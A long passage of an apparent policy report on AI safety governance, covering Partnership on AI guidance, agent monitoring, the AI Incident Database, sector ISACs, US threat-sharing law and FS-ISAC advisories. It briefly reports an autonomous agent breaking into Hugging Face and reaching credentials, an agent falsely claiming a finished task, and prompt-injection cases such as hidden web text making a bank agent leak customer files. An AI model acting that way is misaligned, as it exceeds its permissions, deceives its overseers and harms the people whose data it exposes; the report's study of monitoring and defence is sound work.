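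These are good reasons to publish guidance, but they don't explain why it lacks thresholds. Tailored guidance can still be exact. The Partnership could have recommended, for example, that a developer withhold a model's weights if it gives novices a measured amount of help with a biological weapon. Srikumar and colleagues admitted in July 2024 that nobody had yet articulated the risk thresholds that might weigh against open release. They had a fair excuse, because the science of testing models was young and any number might have been arbitrary, but that excuse gets weaker with time. Governments and companies had made shared thresholds a priority at the Seoul summit that May, yet the checklists the Partnership issued six months later contained none.

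The lack of sanctions is less of a fault, because a charity that depends on its members' goodwill cannot fine them. The Partnership could still ask its members each year which practices they follow and publish the answers. This would take few resources and put some pressure on companies that decline to reply. The yearly case examples planned in 2023 would have been a step in this direction, and the Partnership did not need a regulator's powers to produce them.

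The guidance may have influenced later rules more than it directly influenced companies. The Partnership wrote the November 2024 checklists partly to inform the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was then in its first draft.

### From models to agents

Since 2025 the Partnership's safety work has focused on AI agents. In September 2025 it published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. Three of its 13 authors worked for companies (OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns), a much smaller share than in the 2023 working group. The others came from the Partnership, universities, think tanks and an advocacy group.

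Real-time failure detection uses automated software to watch an agent while it works, flag unusual behaviour, and then either stop the agent or call in a person. The argument for using it is that agents act directly. A user can ignore a chatbot that recommends the wrong restaurant, but an agent that books the wrong one has already made the mistake by the time the user hears about it.

Three factors determine how much monitoring an agent needs. The first is the stakes, or how serious a failure would be. Summarising a text is low-stakes, while handling medical or financial data is high-stakes. The second is reversibility. An agent in a test environment can usually undo its errors, but a bank transfer or a sent message is hard to take back. The third, called affordances, is how much the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail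 in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

An agent that pays a company's invoices needs close monitoring because it reads financial data, makes payments that are difficult to reverse, and may choose for itself which programs to use. An agent that drafts CVs needs far less monitoring. The authors recommend several layers of checks, because no single control catches everything. For the invoice agent, one check might compare the payee with a list of known suppliers before each payment, and another might look for odd patterns over a series of payments.

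The 2023 guidance sorts models by capability and release, and its monitoring practices mostly concern how a model performs across all its users. The agent report adds a way to sort individual actions by the harm they could do, so the same model can need little monitoring in one product and a great deal in another. This fits how companies now use these systems. The report also gives application developers a more central role, because they often decide what tools an agent gets.

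The report shares the release guidance's weakness of setting no cut-offs. Its examples mark the two ends of each scale, so a company whose agent falls in between has to judge for itself. The report also notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may miss critical failures or overwhelm its operators with false alarms. It leaves open whether the market or government policy will reward firms that pay for monitoring.

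The Partnership has continued this work with a grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Agents of Change*, its chief executive announced a new steering committee on AI safety to continue it. Two other publications from September 2025 covered how governments and international organisations might govern agents.

A later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently generate the records companies need to monitor them, according to Partnership on AI's summary. A company that wanted to follow the 2025 recommendations might therefore lack the records to do so. This finding is more concrete than most of the release guidance, and the makers of a few widely used frameworks could act on it without waiting for every company that deploys agents to agree.

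## Partnership on AI's public reports on synthetic media and AI failures

Partnership on AI got companies to report more on their own practice under its earlier recommendations on AI-made images, video and sound than under its model-release guidance. Organisations that signed up to the recommendations had to publish an account of how they applied them. The Partnership also helped start a public database of AI failures. The two programmes have almost opposite weaknesses, because companies write most of the published accounts about themselves, while the database depends mainly on outsiders.

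### The synthetic media framework

Synthetic media is visual or audio content generated or altered, usually with AI, such as a cloned voice or a video in which one person's face replaces another's. This definition comes from *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, Partnership on AI's February 2023 framework of 20 recommended practices. The framework mainly covers highly realistic content and addresses AI-written text only incidentally.

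The Partnership drafted the framework over a year with more than 50 organisations. A working group and a steering committee each met every two weeks, and the Partnership had the main say over the wording. It deliberately limited policymakers' role in the drafting. Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists the first ten signatories: OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the dating app Bumble, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the human rights group WITNESS, and three start-ups that make synthetic video or voices (Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher).

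The duties depend on what an organisation does, and one organisation can have several roles.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Toolmakers | Explain what a tool can do and its risks; build in ways to disclose that content is synthetic; publish rules of use and try to enforce them |
| Creators | Explain how they got consent from the people shown, with an exception for reasonable art and satire; disclose synthetic elements |
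| News publishers | Label synthetic content clearly; check that the people shown gave consent; correct mistakes promptly |
| Social media platforms | Look for harmful synthetic content; label, demote or remove it; teach users what they may post |

Disclosure takes two forms. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is information inside the file that software can read. One kind is provenance data, a record of the file's origin and edits. The framework recommends an open standard called C2PA, which protects this record cryptographically so that software can detect tampering.

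Many of the duties have qualifications. Toolmakers need only make "best efforts" to add indirect disclosure, and distributors need to label other people's synthetic content only when they "confidently detect" it. A platform with poor detection software therefore has to label less. The Partnership also concedes that durable disclosure is an unsolved research problem. A screenshot, for instance, can lack the original image's provenance data.

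### The case studies

The Partnership compares the framework to a constitution instead of a set of laws, and it does not audit or certify anyone. It mainly requires each signatory to contribute a case example or analysis every year. In an interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, the Partnership said all 18 signatories were required to provide a case study. Each writes about a challenge it has faced, so it can choose one that makes it look good.

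Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) describes how two broadcasters made opposite decisions about using AI to protect the identity of people who spoke to their journalists. The BBC used AI to put different faces on interviewees, while CBC News decided against using AI for this purpose. A swapped face lets viewers see expressions that a blur would hide, but it also puts an invented face into a news report. Partnership on AI's framework permits either choice. The cases are therefore useful to other newsrooms as examples of how the same recommendations can be applied, but they also show how much the recommendations leave to each newsroom's judgment.

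OpenAI's case concerned its image generator, DALL-E, whose pictures people can pass off as photographs. The company was building disclosure into every image. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, concluded from the case that this work was still very much in progress.

As a platform company, Google has to find and label altered content, which gets harder as the volume grows. It recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm, but in Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, it also warns that a simple "AI or not" label can make it harder for users to judge whether content is trustworthy. Such a label describes how someone made a picture, not whether the picture misleads. A holiday photograph with a lamp post edited out would get the label, while a genuine war photograph with a false caption would not. Google has an interest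 in a lighter labelling duty, but the point is sound, and it qualifies one of the framework's central recommendations.

Partnership on AI wrote its own case about faked audio in elections in Slovakia, Pakistan and the United States. Only the people behind the Pakistani audio had consent and disclosed that it was fake. The Partnership argued that following its disclosure recommendations might have prevented harm in two of the three elections. But someone who fakes a politician's voice to mislead voters has no reason to label it, so toolmakers and platforms would have to do so, and most of them have not signed on to the recommendations.

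Provenance data has worked better when the person making the file wants others to trust it. Truepic, which sells image authentication technology, described in its case study how it worked with Microsoft to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine. The records were meant to support prosecutors, according to Partnership on AI's summary.

### What changed, and who still reports

The first ten signatories published their cases, which covered consent, transparency, and the line between harmful and responsible uses, in March 2024. The Partnership then narrowed its attention to direct disclosure, which it considered underexplored. That November, Partnership on AI (2024) released five more cases, from Meta, Microsoft, Truepic, the child-safety group Thorn and researchers at Stanford University. These raised two problems that the original framework hardly addresses. Audiences tire of labels when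 they see too many, and companies struggle to distinguish AI-generated content from content that people only edited with AI. Meta had already changed its approach to labels after feedback from users.

The Partnership drew policy recommendations from these cases. In June 2025 it issued more in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, grouped by audience: toolmakers, creators, distributors and others, including universities and civil society. One recommendation is to support media literacy before labels appear as well as alongside them. This responds to the problem Google described, because a label helps only people who know what it means.

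The framework itself seems to have changed much less. The Partnership promised to review it every year, but its website has no revised version, and the instructions to supporters still mention meetings in 2023.

Membership grew from ten to 18. Meta, Microsoft and Google joined during 2023, and Truepic (2023) announced in September of that year that it had joined. The other new members were Thorn, the technology non-profit Meedan, Code for Africa and the Stanford researchers. In August 2026 the website had only one case study from each of the 18 members. The ten original signatories had by then been members for more than three years, so the yearly reporting duty had in practice become a one-time duty.

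The requirement worked as a condition of joining, but it stopped working when the Partnership would have had to press existing members for a second report.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher who represented a non-profit partner at Partnership on AI, began work on the database in late 2018 with the Partnership's help. McGregor (2020) argued for the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, writing that air travel owes much of its safety to a shared archive of accidents and near misses. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen by a factor of 81 since 1970. AI developers had no such archive, so companies kept repeating one another's mistakes.

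In one of McGregor's examples, a social network plans to add automatic translation. Its risk officer searches the database for "translate" and finds a man who was arrested because his post "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". The officer learns that no technical fix can rule out such errors and that the company should clearly label translations as machine-generated.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in two ways. Aircraft all operate in much the same setting, whereas people use AI for almost anything, as McGregor acknowledged. Aviation investigators also have flight logs and publish expert findings, while the database started with articles from the popular, trade and academic press.

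Disagreements among the Partnership's members influenced the database's design. In 2018 one of its working groups considered endorsing a Google project to reduce bias in image recognition, but could not because members disagreed over whether anyone should be improving image recognition of people at all. McGregor therefore built the database to collect reports without an official interpretation and let others add their own classifications. At first, incidents had only numbers, partly because companies and non-profits would have had trouble agreeing on titles.

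The database opened to the public in November 2020. It later moved to a new non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which was recruiting its founding staff in March 2022. The Collaborative's three voting board members are two professors and the head of a firm that tests AI, so the large developers have no seats, unlike at the Partnership.

The AI Incident Database is short of money. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) appealed for sponsors among companies that sell governance and compliance services, offering them early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These companies profit when their customers worry about AI failures. Their interests differ from those of the Partnership's corporate donors, some of whom made the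 systems that appear in the records. Even so, sponsors with a say in the database could affect what it covers.

### How a report becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a public source, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, to the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls this source a report and the event it describes an incident. If the database already has the incident, an editor adds the report to the existing record. Otherwise, the editor creates a numbered incident with a cautious title and a neutral summary of about 500 characters.

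Experts had still not agreed on what an AI incident is by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The database counts an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors apply five tests:

- A specific event took place, as opposed to a general trend or risk.
- The source shows that an AI system was involved.
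- The system helped to cause the harm, which probably would not have happened in much the same way without it.
- Someone or something suffered harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, or came close to it.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does not count as an incident if nobody relied on it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm, because only outside intervention prevented an injury. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count. A paper that demonstrates a possible attack goes into a separate category called "issues", which the editors created in 2022 after such submissions had accumulated in their queue.

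Most potential duplicates are later reports of a known event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, editors add the regulator's notice to the original incident. When editors find two records of one event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other. They can list a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a "variant" of an earlier incident. Matching reports by hand takes time, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposed software that finds likely matches for the editors.

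By September 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697, according to its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The true total is slightly lower because some numbers have been retired, but it has more than doubled since 2024. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported just over 750 incidents.

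That growth is poor evidence that AI is causing more harm. Two people, Daniel Atherton and McGregor, edit the incidents, and the AI Incident Database credits Atherton alone with contributing 902 new ones, more than half the total. His choice of what to research therefore strongly affects the numbers. Atherton (2026) explained in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-made election videos in Kosovo had led him to search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to the 50% year-on-year rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 that Booth (2026) took from the database for TIME magazine.

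### Why companies seldom contribute

The database's main limitation is that most of its information comes from the news and trade press, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, and little comes from the companies whose systems failed. Journalists rarely know which version of a model was running or how many people it affected, and they miss failures that stay inside a company. Atherton and McGregor expect the records to over-represent rich countries, famous companies and English-language news.

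The editors deal with this partly by marking what they don't know. Titles include words such as "reportedly", and one of the classification schemes separates known causes from possible ones. Paeth and colleagues add that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, because companies may not have kept adequate logs or may not know how a customer modified a system. This fairly defends working with incomplete records, but a company would still usually know far more than a reporter.

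McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that after eight years this has not happened as planned, and blames legal liability. People who sue over a defective product must show harm, and their lawyers would demand to see a company's candid account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while some 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result. Companies sometimes report their own incidents, as OpenAI did with the six cases described in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, but they decide what to disclose and when.

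McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This advice is realistic and could make each company's products safer. But it gives up, at least for now, the central part of the aviation argument, that one company learns from another's failure.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, in which someone attacks or exploits an AI system. Companies are more willing to cooperate on these, and already exchange confidential warnings about other security threats. But security incidents are a small part of the database. Only 11 of the 148 incidents from May to July 2026 were in Atherton's group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. McGregor would also count misuse as a security failure if the model's safeguards should have blocked it. That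 would include some of the scams and deepfakes, but not the wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches or the invented citations in court filings.

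## The National Council of ISACs and how sector centres share threats

Companies have long used their sectors' information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) to tell competitors about attacks on their computer systems, though the same companies say little about their AI failures. The centres have passed on confidential warnings for more than 25 years, and a federal law protects firms that share certain kinds of warnings. The centres have written much less about using AI safely, and most of that comes from FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre.

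### Origins and funding

President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 on May 22, 1998 to protect the country's critical infrastructure, such as power, banking and telephone services. Private companies owned most of it, so the government needed their help. The White House preferred to rely on market incentives and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market".

The White House's white paper on the directive described a single centre that would gather and analyse companies' information, then pass the results to industry and to a threat centre run by the FBI. The sectors instead set up their own centres, the earliest in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. FS-ISAC dates from that year and IT-ISAC, for information technology companies, from 2000. The space industry followed in 2019 and food and agriculture in 2023. Separate centres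 have a practical advantage, because a flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps is urgent news for other hospitals but of little use to a bank.

Most ISACs are non-profits that their members govern and fund. Trade associations run a few of them, including the centres for commercial property and for small broadband providers. The main exception was the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments and used to receive annual funding from Congress (Center for Internet Security, *Election Security Spotlight*). After losing that money, it began charging fees in June 2025. Kizzee (2026) reported in *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* that it had passed 5,000 members with fees in place. Thousands of public bodies therefore value the service enough to pay for it, although the figure doesn't show how many left when it stopped being free.

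### What the National Council does

The National Council of ISACs links the sector centres but does not run them. Its home page gives the membership as 28 organisations, and an older page gives 27. The difference is probably K12 SIX, a centre for schools that joined in July 2026. The list in the council's *Member ISACs* had only 26 entries in November 2026, so the exact number is uncertain. The members cover banks, hospitals, carmakers, airlines, water utilities, railways, defence companies and retailers, among others, but none is a centre for AI.

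Some ISACs serve members outside industry. The Multi-State ISAC's members are governments, the Tribal-ISAC serves Native American nations, and another centre serves more than 620 universities and research institutions. Two of the National Council's members are not ISACs in the ordinary sense. The American Chemistry Council is a trade association with an information-sharing forum, and Healthcare Ready is a charity that keeps medical supplies moving in disasters.

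An organisation can join the National Council of ISACs only if its sector's leaders have designated it as their official forum for sharing threat information. Existing members also vote on whether to admit it. The council says its members voted unanimously in December 2017 to admit the defence industry's centre. A new AI centre would need some recognised group of AI companies to designate it.

Besides the daily and weekly calls between operations staff, the Council holds monthly meetings and runs exercises in which the centres rehearse responding to an attack. It also gives federal agencies one place to reach all the sectors and has an operational role after incidents of national significance, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Elections Infrastructure ISAC is now a member of the National Council*. The Council's chair, Denise Anderson, is also president of Health-ISAC. The vice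 chair comes from the carmakers' centre, and the secretary works for the cable company Charter Communications.

### How a warning travels

Centres rarely publish the full history of an alert, so this example uses an invented bank. Its security staff notice that someone has used an employee's password to enter the payroll system. They find that the employee had typed it into a fake login page after receiving a convincing email. They collect the text of the email and the addresses of the page and the server the intruder connected from.

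The bank submits these details to its ISAC through a members' website and asks the centre to withhold its name. Analysts at the centre remove anything that would identify the bank, such as its logo on the fake page and the names of its internal computers. They also check the evidence, because a careless alert could lead hundreds of banks to block a supplier they need, such as a payroll company hosted on the same server the intruder used.

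The bank then decides how far the information may spread, using the Traffic Light Protocol. This is a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly, for example at one meeting |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
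| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| Green | The wider community, including other firms and centres, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The hypothetical bank might choose "green" for the two addresses, because every sector can use them. It might choose "amber" for its account of how the intruder got past its defences, since other criminals could learn from it. A member must ask the source before sharing something more widely than its label allows. FS-ISAC's public papers on AI are labelled "white", the older name for "clear".

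Security staff get the alert as an email explaining the attack, and their software gets it as a machine-readable record in a format called STIX. The STIX record for the server would contain its address, the date from which the warning applies and the colour label. A companion standard, TAXII, governs how computers request these records from each other. A member's firewall can then start blocking the server within minutes, before anyone has read the email.

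These formats work best for details that software can match exactly, such as an address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. They are less suited to reporting that a certain style of persuasion makes a chatbot drop its safeguards, because the wording will differ each time. Someone would have to read the warning and work out what to test.

At a second bank, staff search their records for the fake page and find that two employees visited it. They reset both passwords and report back to the centre. The analysts now know that the attacker is targeting more than one bank, and they can ask on the Council's next call whether hospitals or retailers have seen the same server.

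### Anonymity and trust

The oil and natural gas industry's centre lets members share information anonymously, which removes one reason to keep quiet, but anonymity can also discourage sharing. At a conference in March 2026, Anderson recalled that banks in FS-ISAC's early days were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from contributing. FS-ISAC made sharing easier, and she said that "when they actually saw who was sharing, they shared more" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Members evidently wanted to know that their competitors were contributing too.

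Anderson also described a case from 2012, when hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. They hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as a large institution. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it start operating again. Anderson is a former vice president of FS-ISAC and so not a neutral source, but his account shows a benefit that few firms could get from an alert alone, since a small bank has no spare experts to call on in an emergency.

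AI could put this trust at risk if centres use it to write or sort their warnings. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre told the same conference that automation might produce noise and break the "chain of custody" that shows where information came from. Members who receive a few false alarms will start ignoring the real ones. Health-ISAC was more open to using AI and was looking into whether it could speed up alerts and help collate public information for daily reports.

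### What the 2015 sharing act protects

A bank's lawyers might still object to sending the report because a customer could sue over privacy, a competitor could allege collusion, or a regulator could use the report against the bank. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) to reduce these fears.

Under the U.S. Code, a company may share two kinds of material for a cybersecurity purpose, with another company or with the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law":

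- Cyber threat indicators, which are details needed to describe or identify a threat. They include security flaws, ways of defeating a security control, tricks that lead a legitimate user to let an attacker in, and the harm an incident caused.
- Defensive measures, which are tools or techniques for detecting, preventing or limiting a threat. A measure that damages someone else's system does not count, so the act gives no cover for hacking back.

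If a company shares this material in the way the law requires, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing. The company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. To be protected when sharing with the federal government, it must generally use the official channel at the Department of Homeland Security. Recipients must respect lawful restrictions that the sender sets, which arguably gives the Traffic Light Protocol some legal force between companies that otherwise follow it voluntarily.

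The antitrust exemption allows competitors to exchange indicators and defensive measures, and to help one another prevent or investigate an attack. It does not allow them to fix prices, divide up a market, organise a boycott or swap customer lists. It would not cover an agreement among AI companies to delay releasing their models.

The act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also bars state and local governments from using shared indicators to take action against a company's lawful activity, although the information may inform rules on preventing cyber threats. A state regulator can therefore use the bank's report when drafting a security rule, but can't use it to penalize the bank for lawful activity.

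Two limits of the act matter most for AI safety. According to the U.S. Code, the act creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one, so a company that discovers an attack may lawfully keep it to itself. The act also protects companies only for sharing information, not for the underlying security failure, so a customer who lost money because of weak security can still sue. It would therefore do little for an AI company whose main fear is a lawsuit over harm its product caused.

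### Would an AI danger qualify?

Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for attacks on computers, and its wording covers some AI dangers much better than others. The table applies the act's definitions to six cases, though courts could read some of those definitions differently.

| Information a company might share | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page that makes a bank's AI agent send out customer files | Yes | It is a way of defeating a security control |
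| A software flaw that an AI model discovered | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| An agent's break-in at another company | Very probably | The agent gained unauthorised access to a computer system |
| Test results showing that a new model finds flaws much faster than older ones | Doubtful | They describe a general ability and no particular attack |
| A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus | Probably not | The danger is to people, while the act protects computer systems and data |
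| An agent's false claim that it has finished a task | Probably not | The lie alone does not threaten a system's security |

The third case has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had broken in and reached some internal datasets and service credentials. The agent's method, the flaws it used and the data it reached all resemble items in the statutory definition.

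Pillsbury's *"Cyber Threat Indicator," as defined by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* reproduces the part of the definition that covers "malicious reconnaissance", and a later item covers malicious remote control of computers. A lawyer could argue that an agent pursuing a test goal has no malice. This would probably not matter much in practice, because the items on security flaws and harm in the U.S. Code (2017) do not require malice.

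The U.S. Code's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service. Asking a chatbot for forbidden advice may fall under that exclusion. If the same person uses the answer to break into a network, details of the break-in would count as threat information.

Companies can still warn one another about dangers the act doesn't cover, but only under ordinary liability and antitrust law. This leaves the least protection for some of the warnings AI safety researchers care about most, such as evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

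### The act's repeated expiry

Congress set the 2015 sharing act to expire after about ten years, in September 2025. Since then it has extended the act for short periods and let it lapse in between. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports "a handful". A law approved on September 2, 2026 set the next expiry date as December 11.

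On December 8, three days before that deadline, the House of Representatives introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund the government until March 19, 2027, and extend the act again. Congress still had to pass it.

Few people in this dispute oppose sharing itself. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November 2026 to extend the liability protections through 2035. They hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul insisted that a long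 renewal include a provision on speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to take over the committee.

The ISACs would keep operating after a lapse, as they did for some 16 years before the act existed. The act would also still protect sharing that took place while it was in force. But companies' lawyers would have to judge each new report without that protection, and some would advise waiting. The repeated short extensions also make it hard to plan anything new that relies on the act. A group of AI companies that wanted to build a permanent warning system in December 2026 could not be sure its legal protection would last until spring.

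The government particularly wants more reports of AI attacks. On November 12, 2026, a presidential task force on AI discussed how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The task force considered possible approaches but adopted no new protection, according to EconoTimes.

### FS-ISAC's AI guidance for banks

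FS-ISAC has written far more about AI than any other centre whose work is public. In February 2024 it published six papers, which FS-ISAC (2024) described as the first standards and guidance of their kind for financial firms. One catalogues attacks on AI systems, and two cover using AI in cyber defence and defending against criminals who use it. The other three cover ethical principles, choosing AI suppliers, and rules for employees' use of outside tools such as chatbots.

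A working group of member firms produced the papers, with a chair from Wells Fargo and a vice chair from American Express. Banks mostly buy AI from other companies and lose money and customers when it fails, so they have a better reason than the developers to ask awkward questions about a product. Their position also narrows their view, since a bank's first concern is its own risk.

FS-ISAC's *Responsible AI Principles* (2024) pairs general advice with specific problems. Customers may type personal details into a bank's chatbot, so the paper suggests a filter that removes those details before the text reaches the model. An attacker may corrupt a model's training data, so the bank should keep verified copies from which it can restore the system. If an AI system blocks a payment as fraudulent, the bank should have a log of the data and rules behind the decision, because the customer may dispute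 it.

The paper warns that a model trained on old mortgage records may repeat past discrimination. It recommends regular reviews and testing with fairness measures, but each firm decides how much bias is acceptable. Two firms could therefore follow the paper and get very different results, as with Partnership on AI's release guidance.

The supplier paper, FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), is more practical and comes with a spreadsheet containing separate questionnaires for the bank's staff and the supplier, an assessment and a final report. The bank still rates the risk by its own methods, because firms differ in size and in how much risk they will take, and the guide leaves numerical scoring to possible later editions. FS-ISAC also offers a permissive and a strict policy for employees' use of AI (Insurance Journal, 2024), so a bank can follow the guidance with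 either approach.

Two publications followed in 2025. One helps executives plan for the uncertainties of adopting AI. The other, FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk*, sets out eight steps for protecting data used with generative AI, including keeping an inventory of where the data came from and limiting who can use it.

### From principles to urgent advice

FS-ISAC's tone changed in April 2026, after AI companies announced models that could find software flaws and combine several of them into a working attack. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026) warned, "Traditional assumptions and approaches for vulnerability management no longer hold." Banks used to have some time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks on it, but an attacker with a capable model may need very little time.

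The April advisory had nine recommendations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC releases advisory on hardening cybersecurity from AI* (2026). An expanded version, FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory*, has 12 and draws on the experience of members with access to frontier models. Much of it is ordinary security work done faster. It advises banks to fix known flaws in internet-facing systems first, replace software that its maker no longer supports, and cut the time allowed for repairs to "hours or days – not weeks". It also advises them to keep software on internal systems at the current or previous major version.

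Security teams already measure how quickly they fix flaws, so an auditor could check these last two recommendations against a bank's records, which isn't possible for most of Partnership on AI's guidelines.

The updated advisory also gives detailed advice on AI agents, centred on the rule that the model should not hold passwords or act directly. Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay suppliers. The model may propose a payment, but separate software checks whether the payment is allowed, makes it and records the result. A person approves anything financial, destructive or otherwise consequential. The bank also limits how many steps the agent may take and how much it may spend. Tricking the model with a false invoice is therefore not enough to move money. Partnership on AI's report on agents relied more on monitoring them and stopping them when something went wrong, and a bank could sensibly use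 both approaches.

The last recommendation is to share intelligence through FS-ISAC, including intelligence about what AI models can do, which goes beyond the usual exchange of addresses and malicious files. The 2015 sharing act may not cover some of this intelligence, since a general account of a model's abilities may not count as a cyber threat indicator.

Members don't have to follow any of this guidance, but a supervisor can give it some weight. OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, links to the April advisory in its notice *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The link creates no duty, but a Canadian bank that ignored the advice and then suffered an attack might have to explain its decision. Only members can read the full version of FS-ISAC's overview of what banks should expect from suppliers in the age of frontier models.

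### The other centres and the Council

In September 2025, Health-ISAC shared seven papers from FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, with its own members, including the supplier guide and the ethical principles (Health-ISAC, 2025). Much of the advice applies to hospitals, which also have to vet suppliers and keep personal data out of chatbots. The examples are about mortgages and trading, so they offer little guidance on medical systems, where a wrong answer can injure a patient.

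IT-ISAC concentrates on threats. It has dedicated forums for warnings about AI, and the subject comes up often in its technical committee and special interest groups. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use and that the government did not need to create a separate centre for it. The exchanges among members may help them defend themselves, but are not public recommendations on how to build or release a model.

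The National Council itself appears to have issued no guidance on AI. Its news page, which goes back to 2015, has announcements of new members and elections, and articles about the value of ISACs, but nothing on AI practices. In March 2026 Anderson told the security conference that the Council was considering a cross-sector working group on AI. The news page had no announcement of the group by the time K12 SIX joined the Council in July. Members of the group would exchange information and good practice on using AI responsibly, which would help hospitals and water utilities more than it would influence the companies that build the models.

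## United States plans for an AI information-sharing centre

Since January 2025 the US government has been trying to set up a warning system for AI companies like those that banks and hospitals already have. In July 2025 the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which had apparently not opened by December 2026. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has built a clearinghouse for software flaws, and a presidential task force has told AI developers to report their incidents promptly.

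### CISA's playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025, six days before Donald Trump returned to office. The playbook is for organisations that provide, develop or adopt AI, according to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). They can use it to share information voluntarily through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's standing partnership with private companies and other governments.

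CISA prepared the playbook with two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other. CISA announced that about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part. The organisers wanted to see how companies would respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and what they would need to tell each other beyond the usual details of a cyberattack. At the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

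CISA asks a firm to describe what happened, how its staff noticed, which AI system was involved, who was harmed and what the firm has done about it. It also asks for technical traces of the attacker, so that other firms can search their own records for them. The playbook sets out what CISA may do with a report, so a firm can judge the consequences before sending one.

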